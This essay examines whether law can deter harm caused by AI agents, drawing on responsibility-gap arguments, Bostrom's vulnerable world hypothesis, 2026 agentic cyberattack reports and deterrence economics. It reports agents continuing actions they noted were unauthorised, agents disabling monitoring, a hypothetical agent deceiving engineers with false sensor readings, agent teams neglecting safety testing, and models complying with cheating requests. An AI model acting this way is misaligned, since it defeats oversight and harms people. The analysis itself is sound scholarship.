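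The records from the Hugging Face incident make it harder to dismiss the question of blame. One agent wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Others noted that what they were doing might be unauthorised and continued. A person who continued after noting this would have seen the moral problem and ignored it. A sceptic could reply that a model trained on human writing will produce such sentences whether or not it understands them, and that its written reasoning may not show what drives its behaviour. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether the agents understood what they wrote or acted on it.

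Even if an AI agent could deserve blame, the people around it would not automatically deserve less. An employer that fails to supervise a dangerous employee is still careless when that employee knowingly commits a crime. But a company might benefit if its AI agent could also be blamed, because it could call the agent's decision an intervening cause under Moore's rule. This defence would sound more persuasive the more the agent resembled a person, unless the act was foreseeable or a statute such as AB 316 ruled the defence out.

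### Deterring the agent directly

In *Hard AI Crime* (2024), Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor set aside blame and ask whether the law could deter an AI agent instead. A hard AI crime is conduct by an AI system that would be a crime if a human did it, but for which nobody, human or artificial, can legitimately be punished. Their example is a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts to prevent this. They propose dealing with such agents outside the criminal law.

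Nerantzi and Sartor's proposal draws on the economic theory of crime, which assumes that offenders weigh the gain from a crime against the expected penalty. People often don't behave that way, but an AI agent that pursues a numerical score might. Nerantzi and Sartor call such an agent a *machina economica*, a machine version of the perfectly rational person in economics textbooks. It may be impossible to blame such a machine meaningfully, but it can still weigh a penalty against a gain.

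Suppose market manipulation would add a million points to a trading agent's score and has a 20 per cent chance of being detected. A penalty of more than five million points would make honest trading the better choice. The main attraction of this idea is that it does not require the agent to feel guilt or fear prison.

A penalty deters an agent only if it affects something the agent pursues. A judge could fine the agent five million dollars, but its behaviour would not change unless the developer had trained it to avoid losing money that way. The law can use the fears and attachments people already have, but an agent has only what its training and instructions have given it. A law meant to deter agents would therefore mostly regulate how developers train them.

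Penalties also have to be larger when an agent is less likely to be caught. If the trading agent could reduce its chance of being caught to 1 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed 100 million points, and the agent would have more reason to hide its actions. According to Bonta, as reported by Boone, OpenAI had found that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Agents can also misjudge what will earn a reward, as they did at Hugging Face, so they could misjudge penalties too.

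These problems are worst in version D. To set an effective penalty, the developer has to know roughly what the agent values and how much, but nobody knew about this agent's aim. General training against criminal behaviour might still restrain an agent with an unexpected aim. Developers have good reason to try it, although it would be more like giving the agent better values than threatening it with punishment. A badly chosen penalty could also be dangerous. For example, an agent trained to avoid power cuts above all else might refuse to disconnect a fallen cable that was about to start a fire.

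### When the answer is nobody

Matthias's argument that nobody is responsible does not follow just because an agent chose its own aim. For nobody to deserve blame in version D, all of the following would have to be true:

1. No human wanted the blackout or gave the agent its aim, whether openly, through planted instructions or by defeating a safeguard.
2. The developer tested and monitored the model as carefully as the danger required, and neither its own evidence nor published incidents gave it reason to expect behaviour of this kind.
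3. Everyone who saw a warning passed it to somebody who could act on it, and that person responded reasonably.
4. The grid company limited the agent's access so that no foreseeable malfunction could black out the region, and the agent got past those limits in a way that nobody could have foreseen.
5. The employee had no reason to think the task was dangerous, and nobody carelessly prolonged the blackout once it began.
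6. The agent was not itself capable of deserving blame.

The Hugging Face incident does not appear to meet the third condition, since staff saw warnings in May and June that did not lead to an adequate response. Whether it meets the second is doubtful too. OpenAI may dispute how much blame follows, but it would have difficulty arguing that no human bears any responsibility.

In the blackout case, the fourth condition is the hardest to meet, because a power cut is an obvious risk of letting an agent operate the switches. The grid company would have a better case if the agent could only write reports and two engineers had to approve every disconnection. Suppose the agent then used a made-up report and false sensor readings to convince the engineers that an explosion was imminent, and they reasonably cut the power. Perhaps nobody would be to blame, but only if nobody had reason to expect that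 kind of deception. That will be hard to establish now that Bonta has publicly accused OpenAI of developing models that try to deceive their monitors.

Someone may have to pay even when nobody is to blame. The families might still have a product liability claim in the European Union, while in England they would probably bear the loss themselves unless a rule of strict liability applied.

A court can also find nobody liable when somebody was in fact to blame. In an ordinary negligence case, the families would have to prove that a particular defendant was careless, while the companies would not have to prove that all six conditions were true.

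## What the vulnerable world hypothesis says about deterrence

When a court finds nobody liable for a disaster, the victims may go uncompensated, and other people may conclude that they could cause similar harm and get away with it. How dangerous that would be depends on what restrains people who could cause mass harm. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers the extreme case, in which technology has put the power to devastate civilisation within reach.

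### The urn and the black ball

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided one mainly through luck. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew this until physicists worked it out. Bostrom imagines a world in which a piece of glass, some metal and a battery were enough to make one. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed those materials from the world, and he expects many cities would have been destroyed.

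Stated more exactly, the hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
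2. **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when countries' vital security interests are involved.
3. **Diverse motivations.** There are a great many actors with a recognisably human range of motives. Many want money, power, status or comfort. A few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

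Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed, because changing the default condition could prevent the disaster.

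He describes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | How the devastation happens | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual brings it about | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials |
| Type-2a | A few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so | A superpower that strikes first can escape retaliation |
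| Type-2b | A great many people each have an incentive to do slight damage, which adds up | The climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases |
| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and people who mean no harm set it off | A physics experiment converts the planet into an exotic form of matter |

A Type-1 vulnerability can arise if moderate harm is extremely easy to cause, so that hundreds of people each destroy a city, or if extreme harm is moderately easy to cause. If a five-person team needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions, only one team anywhere would have to succeed.

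### Why Bostrom thinks deterrence is not enough

The vulnerable world hypothesis implies that harsher punishment and better detective work would not be enough to prevent attacks with sufficiently destructive technologies. Bostrom says that deterring people "makes good sense" and lists it among possible countermeasures, along with controlling dangerous information, restricting materials, taking more care over risks, and surveillance that lets the authorities stop an attack. But he concludes that deterrence would be inadequate for such technologies "even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught", because of the residual, the people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

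By Bostrom's definition, the "apocalyptic residual" includes people who would accept their own death in order to destroy a city, and such people have little reason to fear prison. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

Bostrom therefore concentrates on stopping attacks before they happen. In one illustration, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious activity, and officers can send the police or a drone. Such a system could stop an attacker indifferent to punishment. Bostrom pairs this kind of policing with stronger global governance, because surveillance at home does not stop governments from attacking one another. He acknowledges that both could help despots, and he does not judge whether they would be worth having overall.

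### What holds everyone else back

Bostrom still has to explain why most people with destructive power would not use it. He writes that only someone with very unusual values would blow up a city "at great cost and risk to himself". That includes harsh legal penalties, since destroying a city remains a serious crime in his scenario. His figure of one in a million is therefore an estimate of the share of people who would not be restrained by self-interest, conscience or fear of punishment.

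Bostrom's example of a Type-2a vulnerability also depends on deterrence. During the Cold War, each superpower could expect retaliation if it attacked first, partly because neither could reliably destroy the other's missile submarines. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes those submarines easy to track, and expects that mutual fear could then easily lead to all-out war. In that example, removing a threat of punishment makes governments with fairly ordinary motives much more dangerous.

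The line between Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" and people whom punishment could deter is not sharp. His list of reasons for mass destruction includes ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity. An extortionist usually hopes to spend the money, and someone who is merely curious may not be willing to risk a life sentence. Bostrom notes that malicious hackers already have many of these motives, and that some have disabled city services for ransom. He adds that far fewer people would be willing to use nuclear weapons.

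An invented calculation shows how much could depend on people outside the residual. Suppose 100 million people can use AI agents capable of mass harm:

- If one in a million cannot be deterred, 100 people will act whatever the law does.
- If only fear of punishment restrains another one in 10,000, that group contains 10,000 people.
- If 1 per cent of that group stop being afraid, 100 more people will act, and the number of attackers doubles to 200.

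The proportions are guesses, except the first, which follows Bostrom's lower bound. But the group that fear restrains could easily be much larger than the residual. In that case, a small loss of fear would add as many attackers as there are in the residual.

### Why twice as many attackers may not mean twice the risk

Bostrom argues against treating that doubling as decisive. He estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a future technology will be. If it let an average person kill at least a million people, he considers a death toll of one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive roughly equally likely. Devastating civilisation could therefore take anywhere from one attacker to more than a thousand.

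Suppose the number of successful attackers needed lies between 1 and 10^k, and each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) is equally likely. If A people attack and all succeed, the probability that there are enough of them is log₁₀(A)/k. Halving or doubling A changes this probability by about 0.30/k, which is 10 percentage points if k is 3 and 5 if k is 6.

Bostrom's estimate is slightly different because it is a share of the existing risk. If the worldwide residual, A, is 8,000, then log₁₀(A) is about 3.9. Halving the residual removes 0.30/3.9 of the risk, or about 8 per cent, which is within his range.

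With six orders of magnitude, the invented calculation gives these results.

| Who attacks | Number of attackers | Probability of devastation |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the residual | 50 | 28% |
| The whole residual | 100 | 33% |
| The residual, plus 1 per cent of those whom only fear restrains | 200 | 38% |
| The residual, plus everyone whom only fear restrains | 10,100 | 67% |

A slight loss of deterrence therefore changes the risk of devastation about as little as a modest reduction in the residual does. A complete loss would multiply the number of attackers by about a hundred and double the risk in this example, so losing deterrence can be very dangerous even when it is far from sufficient.

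The logarithm applies only to the chance of crossing the threshold for devastation. The number of smaller disasters grows in direct proportion to the number of attackers. If 100 people each caused a blackout that killed 400, 40,000 people would die, and with 200 attackers 80,000 would. It would take about three million such blackouts to kill 15 per cent of the world's population. Fear of punishment could therefore save many lives with little effect on the outcome that most concerns Bostrom.

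The formula also treats the number of attackers as fixed. Bostrom thinks people would be more likely to consider destroying a city once somebody had done it. An attacker who visibly escaped punishment might encourage more imitators than one the police caught within a week.

### Where AI agents fit

An agent could contribute to a Type-1 vulnerability by giving one member of the residual the skills of a whole team. An attack would then take fewer resources and be easier to hide. A five-person plot can fail because somebody loses their nerve or talks to the police. Someone who has removed their agents' safeguards can work with fewer accomplices who might do either.

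Careless users are closer to Type-2b. Someone who turns off an agent's requests for approval saves a little time and adds a small risk for other people. Bostrom suspects that very small benefits are enough to make people act this way. He imagines an action that saves each person a fraction of their annual income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half the world.

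Ordinary punishment is most promising here because the users have ordinary motives, and a penalty only has to outweigh a small convenience. In the climate example, Bostrom points out that governments can hold polluters accountable afterwards and tolerate missing a few, because the damage builds up slowly. The comparison fails if one careless user can black out a region. Governments would also have to agree to impose the penalties, and each might prefer to leave that to the others.

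Competition between developers resembles a Type-2a vulnerability. In a footnote, Bostrom describes a race to build machine superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch its system before it is safe or lose its lead to a competitor willing to take more risk. No developer wants a disaster, but each accepts a risk that falls mostly on other people. Legal penalties could change that choice if they applied to every serious competitor. They would do less if a government shielded its own companies to help them win.

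A more dangerous variant of version D, in which an agent pursued an aim nobody had given it, could be a Type-0 vulnerability. Bostrom uses this category only when even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead, because they mistakenly believed that the benefits outweighed the risks. If a developer shortened its tests to keep up with a rival, the disaster would be Type-2a instead. The threat of liability might persuade developers to look harder for hidden dangers, but it cannot make them avoid dangers that nobody can find.

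The hypothesis is harder to apply to an AI agent that acts on its own aims, because Bostrom assumes a large population with recognisably human motives. Nielsen (2023) objects in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the terms "governance" and "diverse motivations" might be unclear when applied to forms of life very different from humans. The objection also applies to AI agents, since a penalty deters them only if training has given them something to lose.

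Bostrom's estimate of the residual also assumes that people differ from one another, so that a large population will contain a few who are willing to do almost anything. Copies of the same AI model don't vary independently in this way. If a model with a million copies has a dangerous aim, many of the copies may share it, and the number of attackers could jump from zero to a million without passing through any of the figures in the table.

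Bostrom doubts that anyone could change human motives enough to remove the Type-1 threat without re-engineering human nature worldwide. But because copies of an AI model are similar, a developer can retrain the model and replace the copies it controls, although it may struggle to check that the dangerous aim has gone. American agencies already plan for agents that get out of control. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents, which is closer to emergency planning than to deterrence.

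### Objections to the hypothesis

Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but also describes a rival, the Friendly World Hypothesis, under which technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. He thinks there are many positions between the two, and that people's views on this question explain much of their disagreement about the risks of advanced AI.

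He also argues that whether a dangerous recipe exists depends on more than the laws of physics. Whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on which antibodies people can already make. Similarly, an AI agent that could black out a region with remotely operated switches might be harmless where engineers have to operate them by hand. Making targets harder to damage is therefore another possible response, though Bostrom's emphasis on policing can obscure it.

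However, Nielsen does not think a good safety record proves much. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, and would have no reason to fear one until their chemists learned how to start one. The fire could then spread across the planet, because burning magnesium can draw oxygen from carbon dioxide.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković offers his two proposals as additions to Bostrom's policies, though both challenge parts of Bostrom's argument. He thinks Bostrom's urn metaphor makes invention look too random. He believes researchers could map possible technologies and locate the dangerous ones in advance, much as a good mechanic knows which parts of a car are likely to fail. Such a map would help governments, but it might also help attackers. Bostrom warns that assessing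 a risk can increase it by revealing dangerous information.

Ćirković also argues that experience can push people into the residual, and that totalitarian government is an important cause. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death and the state sends her to a labour brigade. Ćirković worries that expanded surveillance and policing could radicalise people even if governments meant well. Harsh or arbitrary punishment might do the same, so a government that tried too hard to deter attacks could create new attackers.

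A novel cannot show how much repression would enlarge the residual, and on Bostrom's logarithmic scale, moderate increases or decreases in its size have only a limited effect on risk. If surveillance doubled the residual but stopped nine attackers in ten, successful attacks would still fall by 80 per cent. Likewise, persuading half the residual to give up violence would reduce the risk of devastation only slightly. Ćirković's concern becomes much more serious if repression could increase the residual tenfold or more, or if surveillance worked poorly.

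### Attacks using AI agents in late 2026

Recent cyberattacks offer some evidence of what happens when powerful tools become cheap. On 22 September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were releasing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency pointed to hacking frameworks, which direct AI agents through the stages of a break-in, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to models.

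The American cybersecurity agency CISA gave a similar warning on 1 December. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. A spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies attackers had breached this way (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts (Otto, 2026, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*).

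On 5 December, the FBI described campaigns around the world since at least October and a broader shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks". Its announcement, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), uses "super intelligence" where most people would write "artificial intelligence", because a presidential order requires American agencies to use that term.

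None of these agencies published a total number of attacks. The most specific figure concerns ARTEX, an open-source security-testing framework that attackers began to misuse within weeks of its release in July. The code-sharing site GitHub stopped hosting it on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) relays a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November. Of these, 7,596 (90 per cent) first appeared after GitHub removed the code. Some panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the figure is not a count of attackers. The number that appeared after the removal still supports Bostrom's doubts about controlling dangerous information once it has spread.

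The attacks do not show that anyone has drawn a black ball. Agents have made a familiar kind of harm easier to cause, but they are still some way from making mass destruction easy. The NCSC found that the agents were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. CISA likewise says that the frameworks have increased the speed and scale of attacks without changing the techniques.

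The attackers also don't seem to belong mainly to the apocalyptic residual. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) concludes that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX. A credible threat of prison could deter criminals who want money, but hackers working for a government may expect that government to protect them. According to ThreatRoundup, people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, so there is usually a person to punish.

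The FBI's announcement, however, did not identify any of the attackers or report any arrests or charges (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). That is weak evidence that they will escape, because investigations of computer crime can take years. The rise in attacks also does not prove that people have become less afraid of punishment, since cheaper tools could explain it. The NCSC says that today's frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but detecting an attack does not reveal who ordered it.

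## How unclear responsibility weakens deterrence

Most people who could cause mass harm with an AI agent do not want to destroy civilisation, so the threat of prison or damages could still deter them. It deters them less if they expect to escape the penalty, and economists have a simple model for working out how much less.

### The expected penalty

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published 1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. Under this assumption, offenders can have ordinary motives and differ from other people only in the costs and benefits they face.

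The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to take a risk. The threat of damages deters the company if

p × q × min(H, A) > S

Here p is the extra chance of harm, q is the chance that a court then makes the company pay, H is the harm, A is what the company owns, and S is what it saves by taking the risk. The payment is min(H, A), the smaller of H and A, because the company cannot pay more than it owns.

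Suppose the grid company saves $2 million a year by running its agent without supervision. This adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a blackout that causes $5 billion of harm ($4 billion for the 400 deaths and $1 billion for property damage). The added harm averages $5 million a year, which is more than the company saves, so it ought to pay for supervision. But its financial incentive to do so depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for.

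| The company's position | Expected damages per year | Is it cheaper to supervise? |
|---|---|---|
| It can pay in full, and a court is certain to make it | $5 million | Yes |
| It owns only $200 million | $0.2 million | No |
| It can pay in full, but courts hold it liable 40 per cent of the time | $2 million | It makes no difference |
| It owns $3 billion, and courts hold it liable half the time | $1.5 million | No |

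In the last row, skipping supervision is cheaper only because both weaknesses are present. A company with $3 billion that was certain to be held liable would expect to pay $3 million, and one that could pay in full but had an even chance of escaping liability would expect to pay $2.5 million. Either company would choose supervision.

The model leaves out a lot. Nobody knows the chance of a blackout this precisely, and many managers would supervise the agent because they do not want to kill anyone. But the law also has to restrain managers who care mainly about the $2 million.

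### Five weak links

The expected penalty can shrink for five reasons, and each of them helps some people in the chain more than others.

| Weak link | What goes wrong | Whom it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Investigators cannot prove who was behind the harm | People who defeat safeguards, and users who hide their identity |
| Proof of fault | Everyone knows which companies were involved, but the victims cannot show that they were careless | Developers, and to a lesser extent deployers |
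| Division | Each party expects to pay only part of the bill, or leaves the danger to the others | Developers, deployers and their suppliers |
| Inability to pay | The damages are more than the defendant owns | Individual users and small deployers |
| Sheer scale | The harm exceeds what any company could pay, or no court is left to hear the claim | The largest developers, and anyone able to devastate civilisation |

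### Finding the culprit

Punishment depends on a series of steps, each of which can fail. Suppose a stranger hopes to extort $1 million by planting instructions in a document that the grid company's agent will read, and would pay $5 million to avoid the prison sentence. Investigators identify a third of such people, police arrest half of those identified, and courts convict 60 per cent of those arrested. The chance of prison is then 10 per cent and the expected penalty is $500,000, so the crime looks attractive.

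Attribution is the first step, and the other steps depend on it. AI agents can make attribution harder, because an agent may act long after someone wrote its instructions, and from a computer with no connection to that person. Even OpenAI, which had its own records to search, was slow to recognise its agents in the Hugging Face break-in, and someone who runs a downloaded model at home may leave no records.

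A legislator might try to make up for this with longer sentences. In Becker's model, a sentence the stranger dreaded twice as much would deter as well as doubling the chance of conviction. But Becker also noted that people with judicial experience generally thought the probability of punishment mattered more than its severity, and later research mostly supports them.

Nagin concludes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of getting caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Penalties rise sharply when young offenders in Florida turn 18 and move to the adult courts, but a careful analysis of their criminal histories found almost no drop in offending at that age. In Richmond, Virginia, a programme that threatened people with much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect on gun homicides. Under California's "three strikes" law, however, arrest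 rates were about 20 per cent lower among people who faced 25 years or more for their next serious offence than among a similar group who did not. Even so, the cost of such long imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

The punishment still has to be unpleasant enough to deter people. In a randomised trial that Nagin describes, the imminent threat of a short time in jail strongly motivated people to pay overdue fines. He thinks the first months of a sentence provide most of the deterrence and that adding years to an already long sentence adds little. One possible reason is that much of the harm to the person comes with the arrest, when they may lose friends, standing and work.

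Nagin's evidence is mainly about street crime. Someone who spends weeks preparing an attack with an AI agent might think harder about the length of the prison sentence than a teenager stealing a car would. Still, relying on severe penalties for planting instructions or bypassing safeguards would be risky if the police rarely catch anyone.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) combined the results of 58 studies of corporate crime. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and that result was not consistent across types of study. Combinations of measures worked more reliably. These findings are a reason for caution about applying the deterrence model to companies, since it predicts that a large enough fine should work by itself.

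### Proving fault

After the blackout, the grid company and the developer would be easy to identify, but they cannot be sure whether the families could prove that they had been careless. At a 40 per cent chance of liability, the grid company only breaks even by supervising its agent, and at any lower chance it loses money.

The company can also partly influence that chance. Suppose the families would have a 60 per cent chance of winning with complete records and a 30 per cent chance with patchy ones. By keeping patchy records, the company cuts its expected damages from $3 million to $1.5 million, and running the agent unsupervised becomes profitable.

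A true responsibility gap weakens deterrence less than it first appears to, because there was no carelessness to deter. A careless company that can pass itself off as careful is a greater danger to deterrence.

True gaps do affect whether companies use agents at all. Suppose even a supervised agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing the blackout, and using it saves the company $3 million a year compared with employing engineers. The expected harm is $5 million a year, which exceeds the savings, so the company should keep the engineers. Under negligence law, however, a careful company pays nothing for the harm it causes, so it has a financial incentive to switch to the agent.

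### Sharing the bill

Suppose the developer, a cloud provider and the grid company always split the damages equally, regardless of fault. Each would expect to pay about $1.67 million a year in damages if the agent ran unsupervised. The grid company would then not spend $2 million on supervision, though it would if it had to pay all the damages.

Negligence law can avoid this problem if the other two companies have been careful, because the grid company is then the only one at fault and faces the full $5 million. But if the other two have also been careless, its share falls back to $1.67 million, so each company's carelessness reduces what the others would pay for their own.

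Courts can also make one defendant pay everyone's share of the damages, which protects victims when the other defendants have no money. This may reduce the pressure on smaller defendants, because claimants concentrate on the richest one. In a student essay, *Does Tort Reform Matter in Environmental Outcomes?*, Marchand (2016) found that firms released less hazardous waste after American states limited this rule. Marchand also cites research showing fewer childbirth complications after similar reforms, perhaps because doctors became more likely to be held liable for their own mistakes. These findings are suggestive at best for AI, where a defendant such as a grid company's supplier may be too poor to pay even its own share.

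People in a group may also neglect a danger because they assume someone else is dealing with it. AI agents do something similar. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping costs below $1,000 per patient, and no program could do both. Either a single agent did the work, or a project manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents.

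With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix it. Those three differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap.

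Telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. Putting one of them in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change anyone's work, worked better. Across the five models, this raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over ordinary teams, although the results were uneven for two of the models. Adding a written statement of the safety requirements increased the improvement to about 32 points and made it more dependable.

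The agents faced no penalty, so the experiment does not measure deterrence. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were smaller and neglected responsibility explained them less well. But the result fits a familiar problem in human organisations. If the grid company made one engineer responsible for the agent and gave that engineer the power to switch it off, warnings would be less likely to get lost, and a court would know whom to question.

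### Too poor to deter

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that people who can cause more harm than they can pay for take too little care. They also do dangerous things that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm. This is because someone who owns $30,000 will treat an accident that costs $100,000 the same as one that costs $30,000. One of Shavell's examples is an electricity company that owns $100 million and builds a nuclear power station that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

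In the blackout example, even if the company were certain to be liable, spending $2 million on supervision would be worthwhile only if it had at least $2 billion. It has $200 million, a tenth of that.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose supervision halves the annual chance of a blackout, from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Under strict liability, the company pays for any blackout, so supervision only halves its expected damages. Under negligence, supervision frees it from liability, which saves it twice as much. The company would therefore pay for supervision once it owned $1 billion, instead of the $2 billion needed under strict liability. This advantage shrinks if a careless company can argue that supervision would not have prevented the blackout, or if the families cannot prove carelessness.

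Poor companies also have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the grid company bought insurance for the full $5 billion, 96 per cent of the premium would cover losses it could not have paid without insurance.

Evidence from oil and gas drilling suggests that companies do behave this way. In 2001, Texas began to require drillers to buy insurance for damage that exceeded their own assets. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms' environmental performance then improved substantially. According to *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019), violations of water protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst records left the industry. This is what we would expect if small drillers had been taking risks that others would have paid for.

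In 1998, the US Supreme Court made it harder to charge parent companies for cleaning up pollution by subsidiaries that had run out of money. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compares factories in parts of the country where courts had held parents liable fairly readily with factories where the rule had always been narrow. Over the next five years, toxic pollution of the ground rose 5 to 9 per cent more in the first group. Those factories did not produce more, but they made 15 to 17 per cent fewer pollution-reducing improvements to their production processes. The change was concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances.

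An increase of 5 to 9 per cent is modest, but the ruling removed only part of the threat, and regulators still had other powers over the factories. The effect could be larger where the threat of damages is a company's main reason to be careful.

Inability to pay weakens deterrence less for people who intend harm than for people who are careless, because people who intend harm still face the threat of prison.

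### When the harm is too large for any court

Once the damages from a disaster exceed a company's assets, the company loses no more money if the disaster is worse. A grid company with $200 million in assets has no more financial reason to avoid a $500 billion disaster than an equally likely $5 billion one.

Few companies could pay for even the smaller cases of mass harm. Akey and Appel report that the US government claimed pollution cleanup costs of $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of the money. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) warn in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* that the failure of an AI system in charge of critical infrastructure could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which may be more than insurers can cover.

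If civilisation collapsed, there might be no courts to hear lawsuits and no government to imprison anyone. The people responsible could die too, but that gives them only a weak reason to be careful. Suppose an executive can release a model early at a one in a million risk of killing 15 per cent of the world's population. The expected toll is about 1,200 deaths, or $12 billion if each life is valued at $10 million. The executive's own expected loss, given a 15 per cent chance of dying in the disaster, is $1.50. An executive would therefore hold back only out of concern for other people or because a regulator had intervened beforehand.

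### When a machine does the cheating

Conscience restrains many people whom the law would never catch, but delegating to a machine may weaken that restraint. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments. In the simplest experiment, people rolled a die ten times in private and reported the results, so they could easily lie. They earned one cent for reporting a one and up to six cents for a six.

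In an experiment with 597 people, about 95 per cent of those who reported their own die rolls were honest. The others had to let a machine report for them. About 75 per cent were honest when they had to tell it which number to report for each roll, and about half were when they trained it by choosing a set of example reports. Among those who only set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. A second experiment, in which people could decide whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

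The dial let people profit from a lie without having to spell it out. The employee in version B of the blackout similarly asks the agent to lower costs without saying how. Vague instructions are also the hardest for a prosecutor to use, because they contain no evidence that the user wanted anything illegal. Instructing an agent this way may therefore do the most both to ease a person's conscience and to reduce their expected penalty.

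Written instructions had a weaker effect. In the die experiment, people asked a machine to cheat about as often as they asked another person. In a second test, they could under-report their earnings to avoid a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 83 per cent of the money and a human helper to declare 85 per cent.

The human and AI helpers differed much more. Human helpers carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests to cheat as much as possible, although they lost money by refusing. The AI models carried out about 60 per cent of such requests in the tax test and 95 per cent in the die test. Their compliance fell most when a message attached to the user's request explicitly forbade the particular kind of cheating.

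Nobody in these experiments risked punishment, the stakes were a few cents, and the models dated from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often people would use a current agent to commit a serious crime. The results still suggest that the law may have to do more to deter wrongdoing when people delegate to machines. One advantage, according to Köbis and colleagues, is that a machine may leave more evidence than a human helper. That is most likely on a commercial service, where the company keeps the user's prompts, and least likely with a downloaded model.

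### Does the weakness matter?

Some of the most dangerous attackers, such as the apocalyptic residual, ignore punishment. Weil and colleagues make a similar point about terrorists, who rarely have assets that a court could seize. But terrorists depend on other people who do have something to lose. A developer can test whether its model helps to build weapons, and a grid company can keep outside documents away from its control room. When the attacker can't be deterred, it matters more to deter the companies that could have stopped the attack.

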